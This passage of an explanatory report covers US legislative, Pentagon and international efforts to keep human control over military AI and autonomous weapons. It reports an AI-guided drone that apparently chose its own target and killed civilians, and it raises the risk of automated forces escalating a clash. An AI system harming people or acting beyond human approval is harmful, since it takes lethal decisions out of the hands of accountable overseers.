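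Congress has tried to make the standard more definite. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and would require operators to be able to supervise the weapons and end an attack. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says it would extend the directive to mission planning, where AI may produce the list of targets. The Senate draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027.

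The Pentagon meanwhile wants to move faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him saying that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it. By December the Pentagon was aiming to establish the command the following October, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for it in Congress as uncertain.

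Oversight has received less attention. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts. Staffing so small an office costs the Pentagon almost nothing, so competition with China can't explain the unfilled posts.

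Careless automation can also lose a country its allies, or even a war. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops (Gallego, 2026). He warned that other countries might respond to an accident by closing their bases or airspace to American forces, and that an enemy might provoke an accident for that reason. A human veto that prevented such an accident could be worth far more than the seconds it took. Two automated forces reacting to each other could also escalate a clash before either government had decided to fight, and a pause for human judgment would then benefit both sides.

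That shared interest makes an agreement possible. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed the day before that no major military operation should rest on a decision by AI alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Bessent did not say whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Requiring approval only for the whole operation would hamper either army very little, so it would be easier to agree on but would give less protection to the people being fired at.

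Wider talks in Geneva the same week produced a slower process. Members of the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The convention decides by consensus, so the countries with the most to lose from a rule can block it.

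Even a binding rule would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they can't see from there whether a drone's software makes it wait for a human's approval. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that people had directed the drone to the station and that AI then appears to have picked the target there, probably the propane tanks. Investigators worked this out from a computer and software they recovered from the wreckage.
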